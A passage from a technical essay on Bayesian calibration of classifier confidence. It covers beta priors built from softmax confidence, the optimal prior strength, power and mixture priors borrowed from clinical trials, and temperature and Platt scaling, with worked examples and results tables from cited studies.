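With $N_0 = 2$, the prior's weight falls to 1/6 after ten labels and about 6% after 31, so it does little lasting damage even when it is badly wrong. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same update with $N_0 = 2$ in a different setting, predicting whether AI systems would succeed on benchmark questions. It tried prior means from 0.1 to 0.9 on 79 pairs of system and benchmark. After 31 labels, the Brier score was between 0.174 and 0.175 for every prior mean. Averaged over labelling budgets from 0 to 31, however, it was 0.242 for a prior mean of 0.1 and 0.200 for a mean of 0.5, because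 the prior matters most when labels are few.

### What the prior is worth in labels

Ergun and colleagues also tried an informed prior, based on the success rate on other benchmarks. It did no better than a constant 0.5 (0.2003 against 0.1996, averaged over budgets). This was a weak test, because for 46 of the 79 pairs the method had too few results for the particular system and used a general average instead, which was close to 0.5. The prior also came from past results, not from stated confidence.

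Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, tested stated confidence as a prior on five trained classifiers, three for images and two for text. They estimated each classifier's accuracy for each class it predicted, using a beta prior with $N_0 = 2$ and $s$ set to its average confidence on all the unlabelled test examples it assigned to that class. They then labelled examples at random, updated the prior and compared the estimates with the accuracies on the full labelled test set. For comparison, they ran the same update with a uniform prior. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated class accuracies in percentage points, averaged over 1,000 runs.

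| Dataset | Uniform prior, 2 labels per class | Confidence prior, 2 labels per class | Uniform prior, 10 labels per class | Confidence prior, 10 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 30.7 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | 29.4 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 13.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 23.9 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
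| DBpedia (encyclopedia texts) | 14.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

With two labels per class, the confidence prior cut the error by about half or more on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the error was smaller with the confidence prior and 200 labels than with the uniform prior and 500 labels (15.0 against 20.5). The advantage had shrunk by ten labels per class, as expected from the weights in the formula.

The prior also helped when the researchers grouped predictions by confidence instead of by class, a grouping closer to the task of correcting confidence. On CIFAR-100, with ten confidence bins and 20 labels in total, the prior reduced the error of the estimated accuracies from 23.2 to 12.8 points. With 100 labels, it reduced the error from 11.0 to 9.3 points.

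The prior improved the estimates even though all five classifiers were overconfident on the full test sets, because a confidence that is somewhat too high can still be much closer to the true value than 0.5. With only 100 labels, the credible intervals were too wide to reveal the overconfidence, so a user might not know that the prior was biased.

That comparison favours the confidence prior, though, because a uniform prior with $N_0 = 2$ pulls an estimate based on two labels halfway towards 0.5, and the DBpedia classifier is right about 99% of the time. A prior that gave every class the same realistic accuracy would probably have beaten the uniform prior too, but Ji and colleagues did not try one. Their results therefore don't separate the benefit of starting near the right overall accuracy from the benefit of knowing which classes are harder.

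Nor did the prior help with every task. To find the single least accurate class in CIFAR-100 by random labelling, a user had to label 81.1% of the test set with the uniform prior and 83.4% with the confidence prior. By that stage each class has about 80 labels, and a prior worth two more makes almost no difference. (They also studied choosing the examples to label, which helped much more with this task.)

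A larger limitation is that the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Ji and colleagues motivate their work with classifiers that move to new environments, but they leave label shift and covariate shift to future work. Their experiments support the claim that stated confidence carries information about correctness, but cannot show that it still does in a new domain.

### Is softmax output a belief?

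Some researchers object that softmax output is only a by-product of the training loss, and that calling it a belief is a mistake. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) quotes Gal and Ghahramani's well-known remark that softmax output "is often erroneously interpreted as model confidence."

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, illustrate the problem with two CIFAR-100 images. A trained network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998, ranking its true class 27th. The raw scores distinguished the images, since the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials was 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. Softmax discards this difference because adding the same constant to every raw score leaves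 its output unchanged. The example shows that the network may contain information about correctness that the confidence omits. A single pair of images does not show that confidence is useless, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on two in a thousand predictions at 0.998.

The loss used in training supplies a reply to the objection. Most classifiers minimise log loss, also called cross-entropy. With two classes, suppose the true probability of the first is $q$ and the network outputs $c$. The expected loss and its derivative are

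$$L(c) = -q\log c-(1-q)\log(1-c), \qquad L'(c) = \frac{c-q}{c(1-c)}.$$

The derivative is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $c = q$. Losses with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is another example. The training loss therefore rewards accurate probabilities, even if softmax output is a by-product of it.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains why minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Training can only find functions that the model can represent. In the paper's example, inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 1/2 in the overlap and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is miscalibrated even at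 its lowest possible loss.

They prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce its expected loss by much. A deep network could make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should have little left to gain from it. They offer this as a plausible explanation, not a proof, of why many recent networks are well calibrated. The argument requires low loss on new data as well as on the training data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets perfectly, so an adjustment that would have helped on new images brought no benefit in training.

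The same condition may not hold in a new domain. Training reduces the loss in the training domain, so a simple adjustment might still reduce it further in the deployment domain.

Pearce and colleagues report that a classifier's confidence is a moderately good indicator of whether an input comes from the training distribution. Across datasets and architectures, a randomly chosen unfamiliar input had lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one 75% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to deep networks learning to respond to the features that distinguish their training classes. Unfamiliar inputs usually contain fewer of these features, so they produce shorter vectors in the last hidden layer. Shorter vectors shrink the raw scores, which lowers confidence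 in the same way as a higher temperature.

This fails when an unfamiliar input lands among the training examples in feature space. Pearce and colleagues found that such overlap explained more of the failures than extreme confidence far from the training data, and that pretrained networks had less overlap. They tested inputs from different datasets, such as images of clothing given to a network trained only on digits, so none of the available classes was right. A hospital has the related but different problem of using confidence to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones on X-rays that differ slightly from the training images.

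The update does not require the network to have beliefs. The prior describes what the user believes, and the user sets it to the network's stated confidence because that confidence is informative. The objection that networks lack beliefs matters only if confidence stops predicting correctness in the new domain.

### Does a group average say anything about one input?

The beta update estimates a group's average accuracy, but a doctor has to consider one patient's image. More labels improve the estimate of that average, but they don't remove the input-specific error from the X-ray example.

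Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this error grouping loss. They tested 15 ImageNet classifiers by grouping predictions with similar confidence, dividing each group into regions of feature space and comparing accuracy across the regions. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. Correcting the whole confidence scale calibrated ConvNeXt on average, but it was still strongly overconfident in one part of feature space and underconfident in another. A text classifier also showed grouping loss on five topics absent from its training, but no sign of it on the five topics it had learned.

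The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss because it misses differences within a region, so finding none on familiar data does not prove that there is none. Still, the pattern is a problem for using stated confidence as a prior, because the same stated confidence seems to cover a wider mixture of easy and hard inputs after a shift, which is when the user wants to rely on it.

A prior, however, does not have to be right for every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues themselves describe a classifier's scores as "generally one's best estimate" of the true probabilities. A user who knows nothing else about an image has no better estimate than its score. With more information, the user can divide the images into smaller groups and update the confidence for each group separately.

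Suppose the classifier gives every X-ray from the new hospital a confidence of 0.9, but it is right on all images from fixed machines and only 40% of those from portable ones. The user labels five images of each kind and finds that the classifier got all five right for fixed machines and two right for portable ones. With $N_0 = 2$, a single update on all ten labels gives $(1.8 + 7)/12 = 0.73$ for every image. Separate updates give $(1.8+5)/7 = 0.97$ for fixed machines and $(1.8+2)/7 = 0.54$ for portable ones, which are much closer to the true accuracies of 1 and 0.4.

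Smaller groups each receive fewer labels, so their estimates depend more on the prior. A group with no labels stays at 0.9 whatever the user finds in other groups, because the update treats groups as unrelated. A stronger prior also keeps the groups' estimates closer together. With $N_0 = 100$, the same ten labels would leave fixed machines at 0.90 and portable ones at 0.88.

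## How much weight the prior should get

The best prior strength depends on how wrong the classifier's stated confidence is. In the X-ray example, a strength of 2 gave much better estimates than a strength of 100. If the classifier had been right on about 90% of each kind of image, the stronger prior would have been better.

### The best strength when the error is known

Suppose a group of predictions has stated confidence $s$ and true accuracy $\theta$, and call $b = s - \theta$ the prior error. The user labels $n$ predictions drawn at random and finds $r$ of them correct. Subtracting $\theta$ from the posterior mean gives its error:

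$$\frac{N_0 s + r}{N_0+n} - \theta = \frac{N_0 b + (r - n\theta)}{N_0+n}.$$

The term $N_0 b$ is a fixed bias from the prior. The term $r - n\theta$ is sampling noise, with mean 0 and variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$. Squaring the error and averaging over all possible samples removes the cross term, which leaves

$$\text{MSE}(N_0) = \frac{N_0^2 b^2 + n\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N_0+n)^2}.$$

This mean squared error is also the average amount that the mistake adds to the group's Brier score. Its derivative is

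$$\frac{d\,\text{MSE}}{dN_0} = \frac{2n\,\big(N_0 b^2 - \theta(1-\theta)\big)}{(N_0+n)^3},$$

which is negative for small $N_0$ and positive for large $N_0$. The error is therefore smallest at

$$N_0^* = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{b^2},$$

whatever the number of labels. Putting this value back into the formula gives an error of $\theta(1-\theta)/(N_0^*+n)$, exactly what $N_0^*+n$ labels would achieve without a prior. The stated confidence is thus worth $N_0^*$ labels.

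With $\theta = 0.7$, the numerator $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.21. A stated confidence of 0.9 is off by 0.2, which makes it as accurate as $0.21/0.04 \approx 5$ labels, while a stated confidence of 0.75 is off by 0.05 and is as accurate as 84 labels. With $b = 0.2$ and ten labels, the mean squared error is 0.040 for the stated confidence alone, 0.021 for the labels alone and 0.014 for the best mixture. The table gives the error for other strengths, again with $\theta = 0.7$.

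| Prior strength | $b=0.2$, 10 labels | $b=0.05$, 10 labels | $b=0.2$, 100 labels | $b=0.05$, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels alone) | 0.0210 | 0.0210 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 0.0157 | 0.0147 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0138 | 0.0096 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.0153 | 0.0059 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.0332 | 0.0022 | 0.0105 | 0.0012 |
| Prior alone | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |

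When the stated confidence is off by 0.2, a user with a strong prior ($N_0 = 100$) has five times the error of a user who ignored the stated confidence, even after 100 labels. A weak prior does little harm in any column, but it misses most of the possible gain when there are ten labels and the stated confidence is nearly correct.

The prior's strength $N_0$ does not have to be precise. If it is $c$ times the best value $N_0^*$, the mean squared error rises by a fraction of at most $(c-1)^2/(4c)$. This bound is 12.5% when the strength is off by a factor of two in either direction, and about 200% when it is off by a factor of ten. A prior with $N_0 \le 2N_0^*$ beats the labels alone on average at every sample size.

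Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, reaches almost the same rule for log loss. He measures the difference between the old and new distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, and finds that a large old dataset should count as $d/(2D)$ observations for a model with $d$ parameters. A single accuracy has $d = 1$, and for small errors $D \approx b^2/\big(2\theta(1-\theta)\big)$, so the rule becomes $\theta(1-\theta)/b^2$. Reznik checked the rule by exact calculation for an old success rate of 0.3 and a new one of 0.5. The best weight was 6.00 observations at every number of new observations from 8 to 512, close to the formula's $0.25/0.04 = 6.25$.

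He also finds that the loss changes little near the best weight, and concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of the difference is enough. That conclusion may call for more caution. Under his formula, giving old data ten times too much weight would add about 3.3 nats of log loss (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural), while the lowest possible excess loss in his example was 3.2 nats over 4,096 predictions.

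### Ten labels cannot reveal the prior error

The formula for $N_0^*$ requires $b$, and a user who knew $b$ would simply subtract it from the stated confidence. Ten labels estimate an accuracy of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.145, so an error of 0.2 hardly stands out from the noise. The squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy is also too large on average, because it includes the sampling noise:

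$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s - \tfrac{r}{n}\big)^2\Big] = b^2 + \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ and ten labels, it averages 0.061 instead of 0.040.

A user might still put the observed accuracy into the formula in place of $\theta$. Suppose the stated confidence is 0.9, the true accuracy is 0.7, and the user checks ten predictions. There is a 12% chance that exactly nine are correct. The observed gap is then zero, so the formula gives an infinite prior strength and the user keeps the wrong confidence of 0.9. If only five are correct, the formula gives a strength of 1.6, so the prior does little to correct an unlucky sample. Averaged over all possible samples, the mean squared error is 0.021, the same as for the labels alone. Estimating the strength from the same ten labels therefore removes the prior's benefit, although any fixed strength from 1 to 22 would have reduced the error.

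The user needs either a rule that works tolerably for many values of $b$ or information about $b$ from other domains.

### A fixed weak prior

The simplest rule is to fix a small $N_0$ in advance. Ji and colleagues and Ergun and colleagues both used $N_0 = 2$. By the safety limit, this choice beats the labels alone whenever the best strength is at least 1, that is, when the error $|b|$ is at most $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. For an accuracy of 0.7, the limit is about 0.46, and an overconfident classifier can be off by at most 0.3 because confidence cannot exceed 1. The error also stays within the limit for any other overconfident group that is right at least half the time.

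The rule can fail for groups that are nearly always wrong, such as the worst of the digit classifiers applied to house numbers. With ten labels, a stated confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, a prior with $N_0 = 2$ raises the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.024. The rule can also fail for an underconfident classifier that is almost always right, though the absolute errors are then small.

For most users, the larger problem with the fixed rule is that it discards information. If the stated confidence is off by only 0.05, it carries as much information as 84 labels, but the rule counts it as two.

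### Discounting old data by a power

Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they want to use patients from earlier trials to supplement a small new one. The patients may have been different, or the standard treatment may have improved since. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, is one of the best-known solutions. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, define it as

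$$\pi(\theta \mid \text{old data}) \;\propto\; L(\theta \mid \text{old data})^{a_0}\;\pi_0(\theta), \qquad 0 \le a_0 \le 1.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the old data given $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ is a vague prior from before any data are seen. With $a_0 = 0$ the old data have no effect, and with $a_0 = 1$ each old observation counts as much as a new one.

For a classifier, the old data can be labelled examples from the training domain that the supplier held out. If $k$ of $m$ old predictions were correct, their likelihood is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{m-k}$. Raising it to the power $a_0$ multiplies both exponents by $a_0$, so the old data count as $a_0 m$ examples with $a_0 k$ correct. If we ignore the vague prior, this is the beta update with $N_0 = a_0 m$.

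Suppose the supplier found 900 of 1,000 predictions correct at a certain confidence, and a hospital finds seven of ten correct at the same confidence. Full pooling gives $907/1010 = 0.90$, so the hospital's labels barely change the estimate. With $a_0 = 0.005$, the 1,000 old examples count as five, and the estimate is $(4.5+7)/15 = 0.77$. The hospital could instead use five of the supplier's examples, chosen at random, at full weight, but it would lose the information about training-domain accuracy in the other 995. Reznik proves that discounting the whole set gives a lower log loss than using a subset with the same total weight.

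The power prior makes the assumption about old data explicit, but someone still has to choose $a_0$, which is the original problem in another form. The normalized power prior treats $a_0$ as unknown and estimates it along with $\theta$. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show how little the data can change the distribution for $a_0$. In one of their examples, the outcome of interest occurred in 70.9% of 302 patients in the old trial and 71.5% of 270 in the new one. Although the rates nearly matched, the uniform distribution they started with for $a_0$, which has a mean of 0.5, hardly changed. Even with unlimited new data that matched the old exactly, its mean would rise only to about 0.6.

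Pawel and colleagues explain that $a_0$ describes how similar the datasets are, so the relevant sample size is the number of datasets. A training domain and one deployment domain give only one comparison, however many examples each contains.

Disagreement has a stronger effect. According to *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023), the learned $a_0$ goes to zero as the data grow if the two sources differ at all. Reznik points out that when the difference is fixed, the best $a_0$ also goes to zero as the old dataset grows, because the product $a_0 m$ should level off at a fixed number of observations. In his view, the only real loss is the failure to reach full pooling when the sources agree.

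### A mixture with a vague prior

A power prior with a fixed $a_0$ keeps its strength even when the new labels clearly contradict it. A robust mixture prior addresses this by combining an informative prior with a vague one. For a group of predictions, it could be

$$\gamma\,\text{Beta}\big(N_0 s,\,N_0(1-s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Beta}(1,1).$$

The weight $1-\gamma$ is the user's probability that the stated confidence no longer applies. In trials, *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* likewise treats the weight of the vague part of the prior as the probability that old and new data conflict.

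The update has three steps:

1. Update each of the two beta distributions with the labels in the usual way.
2. Calculate how probable the observed labels were under each prior. Call these probabilities $Z_I$ for the informative prior and $Z_V$ for the vague one.
3. Replace $\gamma$ by $\tilde\gamma = \gamma Z_I / \big(\gamma Z_I + (1-\gamma) Z_V\big)$, then average the two posterior means with weights $\tilde\gamma$ and $1-\tilde\gamma$.

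Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023), in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*, worked through a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis. From eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients, they derived the informative prior Beta(11, 32), which has a mean improvement rate of about 26%. They gave it a weight of 0.75, gave a vague prior the remaining 0.25, and supposed that four of six new placebo patients improved. That outcome had a probability of 0.043 under the informative prior and 0.143 under the vague one, so the informative prior's weight dropped to 0.475. The estimated improvement rate was 0.47. Without the vague prior, it would have been 0.31, with a 95% interval that ended at 0.44, well below the observed two thirds.

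The same calculation works for a classifier with a stated confidence of 0.9, here with $N_0 = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.75$. If nine of ten checked predictions are correct, the informative weight rises to 0.92 and the estimate is 0.89. If six are correct, the weight falls to 0.32 and the estimate is 0.68, compared with 0.87 for the strong prior alone.

The mixture responds less well to a moderate error. If seven of ten predictions are correct, the informative weight is still 0.67 and the estimate is 0.81, because seven out of ten isn't very surprising for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. If 35 of 50 are correct, the observed accuracy is the same, but the weight falls to 0.12 and the estimate to 0.71. The table compares the mean squared errors of the rules when the stated confidence is 0.9 and the user has ten labels.

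| Rule | True accuracy 0.9 | True accuracy 0.7 | True accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.0090 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| Strength estimated from the same labels | 0.0056 | 0.0212 | 0.0267 |
| Fixed, $N_0 = 2$ | 0.0063 | 0.0157 | 0.0246 |
| Fixed, $N_0 = 100$ | 0.0001 | 0.0332 | 0.2977 |
| Mixture, $N_0 = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.0015 | 0.0235 | 0.0208 |

The mixture works very well when the stated confidence is right and is still safe when it is badly wrong. It does worse than using the labels alone in the middle column, where the shift is large enough to matter but too small to detect with ten labels. A user who expects errors of that size would do better with the weak prior.

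Making $\gamma$ itself uncertain does not help. Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that for a single unknown rate, only the average of $\gamma$ affects the result. Robust priors can limit the damage, but even a more sophisticated mixture cannot remove the trade-off altogether. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* notes that in clinical trials, no method can gain power from outside data and still strictly control the false positive rate.

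### Learning the typical error from earlier deployments

A supplier that has installed its classifier in several hospitals can measure how wrong the stated confidence usually is. This is an empirical Bayes method, meaning that it estimates a prior from related cases. For each earlier hospital, the supplier takes the squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, then subtracts an estimate of the part due to sampling noise. It averages the results to estimate the typical $b^2$, then divides the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ by that estimate to get $N_0$.

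Suppose five hospitals each labelled 100 cases where the classifier's stated confidence was 0.9, and found accuracies of 0.88, 0.75, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.85. The squared gaps between stated confidence and accuracy average 0.0144. About 0.0016 of this is sampling noise, so the typical $b^2$ is about 0.0128. The average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ is about 0.157, so at a sixth hospital the stated confidence should get as much weight as $0.157/0.0128 \approx 12$ labels.

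The five gaps also have the same sign and average 0.10, so the supplier can start the sixth hospital at 0.80 instead of 0.90. The remaining error comes from variation between hospitals, which has a variance of about 0.0039 after removing noise. The 0.80 estimate is also uncertain because it is based on only five hospitals, which raises the expected squared error to about 0.0050. The corrected prior is therefore as informative as about 32 labels.

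The variation between datasets also gives a way to choose $a_0$. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* assumes that the true effects in different trials vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$. Given one old trial with sampling variance $\sigma^2$, the prior for a new trial should have variance $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, because the old and the new effect each differ from the common mean. For normally distributed estimates, a power prior has variance $\sigma^2/a_0$. Setting the two equal gives

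$$a_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2}.$$

Chen and Ibrahim published a relationship of this kind in 2006, and *ANPP* (2024) describes using it as a guide value for $a_0$. If the old datasets differ in quality, each can have its own discount. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version in which the discounts come from a common distribution, so each source also informs the others' discounts.

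Five hospitals are too few to estimate the best strength for the prior precisely. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, an average of five squared gaps has a standard error of about 60% of its value. The best strength could easily be half or twice the estimate, but an error of that size adds at most 12.5% to the mean squared error.

A new hospital unlike the earlier ones is a more serious problem, because the method treats it as another draw from the same population. Suppose the sixth hospital uses only portable machines and the classifier is right on 30% of its images. With a stated confidence of 0.9, a prior strength of 12 and ten labels, the mean squared error is 0.11, five times that of the labels alone. Adding a vague component to the learned prior would help, since a few labels are enough to reveal a gap of 0.6 between confidence and accuracy.

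### Two methods that learn from many domains

The empirical Bayes method described so far estimates one typical error and uses it for every new domain. Machine-learning researchers have tried to predict a separate correction for each new domain, based on its resemblance to earlier ones.

*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the user has labelled data from several other domains but no data at all from the deployment domain when fitting the correction. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a number called the temperature. The paper's method groups the labelled images into eight or nine clusters in feature space and fits a temperature to each cluster. Each new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. The paper compares this method with fitting a single temperature to all the labelled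 images.

They tested the method on Office-Home and on DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, from quick drawings to photographs. On DomainNet, they trained the classifier on two styles, fitted temperatures on three others and tested on the sixth, for all 60 possible combinations. The table gives expected calibration error in percent. The last column shows one Office-Home case, where a classifier trained on product pictures classified ordinary photographs.

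| Correction | DomainNet, average | DomainNet, photographs | Office-Home, products to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.99 | 11.82 | 4.59 |
| Temperature from the training styles | 16.93 | 11.24 | 7.18 |
| One temperature from the other styles | 7.83 | 13.38 | 10.83 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 6.44 | 9.35 | 8.72 |
| Temperature from labels in the new style | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.18 |

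On average, labels from other domains removed about 60% of the calibration error without using any images from the new domain. They helped much less with photographs, and in the Office-Home case they made the confidence worse. The temperatures in that case came from clip art and art, where the classifier's calibration errors were 15.8% and 12.5%. Its calibration error on photographs was 4.6%, so a correction strong enough for clip art and art was probably too strong for photographs. Gong and colleagues arranged the styles by realism and found the lowest errors in the middle of the range, with similar styles on both sides. At the ends, the new domain overlapped less with the other domains.

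Multi-domain temperature scaling followed in 2022 and also fitted corrections across several domains. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) made the correction depend on a few unlabelled examples from the new domain. It studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions and can be overconfident in one subject but underconfident in another.

Their method trains a second, smaller language model to recognise the kind of domain. For training data, they made 20,000 mixtures of labelled domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. For each mixture, the second model receives 20 questions without their answers and predicts a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those with confidence above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. The training loss penalises overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates. A calculation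 then converts the curve into a correction for each confidence level.

The method reduced the calibration error of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, from 0.059 to 0.045 on 2,000 new mixtures of language tasks from XNLI, a collection that covers 150 domains (ten genres of text in 15 languages). On MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects, it reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.053 for PaLM 2 and from 0.109 to 0.074 for LLaMA-65B. Temperature scaling on 20 labelled examples from the mixture increased the error in all three tests, for instance to 0.094 on XNLI.

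The competing method in that comparison chose the temperature that minimised calibration error on the 20 labelled examples, with nothing to hold it near the original confidence. It mostly fitted noise, as happened when the strength was estimated from ten labels. Li, Khandelwal and Guu did not test 20 labels together with a prior, so the comparison doesn't show that 20 labels are less useful than 20 unlabelled questions.

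They also held ten of the 150 XNLI domains out of training and looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers were correct. Their method found one in 74% of the test mixtures, compared with 63% for an average curve from all the training domains and 43% for a curve from 20 labelled examples. The held-out domains were not very different from the training domains, though, because each genre appears in 15 domains and removing ten left every genre represented in training.

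The method assumes that the classifier is about as accurate on questions in the new domain as on similar-looking questions in the old one. As with worlds A and B, we cannot confirm this from unlabelled questions.

Neither method uses labels from the deployment domain, but either could supply the starting point for an update that does. A better starting point should get more weight. A rough estimate of that weight treats the calibration error as the size of $b$ and assumes an accuracy of 0.7. On DomainNet, the uncorrected confidence would then count for at most about 7 labels and the cluster correction for at most about 51. These are upper limits because an average error hides larger errors in some groups and domains. For the classifier that moved from products to photographs, however, the single temperature learned from other styles reduced the limit from about 100 labels to 18.

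## Correcting the whole confidence scale with one or two parameters

The beta update corrects each group of predictions separately, so labels for predictions with 0.9 confidence don't help correct those with 0.6. Fifty labels are too few to correct every confidence level this way. The usual alternative is to assume that the error follows a simple pattern across the whole scale and fit that pattern with one or two parameters.

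### Three corrections

These corrections work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.20 at 0.9. The function $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The corrected confidence $\hat c$ is

$$\underbrace{S\big(\text{logit}(c)/T\big)}_{\text{temperature scaling}}, \qquad \underbrace{S\big(\text{logit}(c)+b\big)}_{\text{intercept only}}, \qquad \underbrace{S\big(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\big)}_{\text{Platt scaling}}.$$

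A temperature $T$ above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away from 0.5. An intercept $b$ moves every confidence in the same direction. Platt scaling does both, using a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$, and leaves the confidence unchanged when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

The table shows the best fit of each correction to the ten predictions used earlier to illustrate the Brier score. Four of the five predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 were correct, and two of the five made with a confidence of 0.6.

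| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| Temperature, $T = 1.81$ | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.213 |
| Intercept, $b = -0.81$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

The intercept alone happens to fit both groups exactly, so Platt scaling gives the same result, with $a = 1$. Temperature scaling cannot lower 0.6 to 0.4 because it never moves a confidence across 0.5.

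With more than two classes, temperature scaling usually divides all the raw scores by $T$ before the softmax, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 with this method and to 0.585 with the log-odds formula. As $T$ grows, the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes when the raw scores are divided, and 1/2 with the log-odds formula. If a classifier with 100 classes is right only 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, dividing the raw scores can lower that confidence to 0.3, but the log-odds formula needs an intercept to do so.

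A hospital whose supplier withholds the raw scores can still use temperature scaling. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that replacing the raw scores with the logarithms of the class probabilities gives exactly the same result. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the raw scores that never changes the predicted class.

### Turning the fit into a prior and an update

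The standard way to fit these numbers is to minimise log loss on the labelled examples. With $y_i$ for the correctness of prediction $i$, the loss is

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log \hat c_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat c_i)\big].$$

Fitting a temperature can fail badly when labels are few. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled examples, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fit raises every confidence to 1. A classifier whose true accuracy is 90% has a 12% chance of making no mistakes on twenty random examples. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1. The fit then can't raise confidence, so it can't correct an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt.

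A penalty on large changes solves the problem more generally. The user minimises

$$L(a,b) + \frac{b^2}{2\sigma_b^2} + \frac{(\log a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}.$$

Suppose the user gives $b$ and $\log a$ independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_a$. The prior density is proportional to $e^{-b^2/2\sigma_b^2}\,e^{-(\log a)^2/2\sigma_a^2}$, and the probability of the labels is $e^{-L}$. The posterior is proportional to their product, so its negative logarithm is the penalised loss plus a constant. Minimising the penalised loss therefore gives the most probable correction under a prior centred on the classifier's stated confidence. Fixing $a = 1$ gives the penalised intercept, and fixing $b = 0$ gives penalised temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. Because the prior is on $\log a$, it treats doubling and halving the temperature as equally plausible.

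The prior needs a parameter setting that leaves the confidence unchanged. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that Platt's original formula has no such setting when applied to the probability itself, because an S-shaped curve cannot reproduce a straight line. The log-odds version does have one, as does beta calibration, a three-parameter alternative that Ji and colleagues used in their fairness study.

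Suppose the user labels 20 predictions with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 14 are correct. Without a penalty, the intercept moves the confidence to the observed accuracy of 0.7:

$$\hat b = \text{logit}(0.7) - \text{logit}(0.9) = 0.85 - 2.20 = -1.35.$$

Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{20 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.49$. Now add a prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. In the normal approximation, each source gets a weight equal to one over its variance, which is 4.2 for the labels and 1 for the prior. The shift shrinks to

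$$-1.35 \times \frac{4.2}{4.2+1} = -1.09,$$

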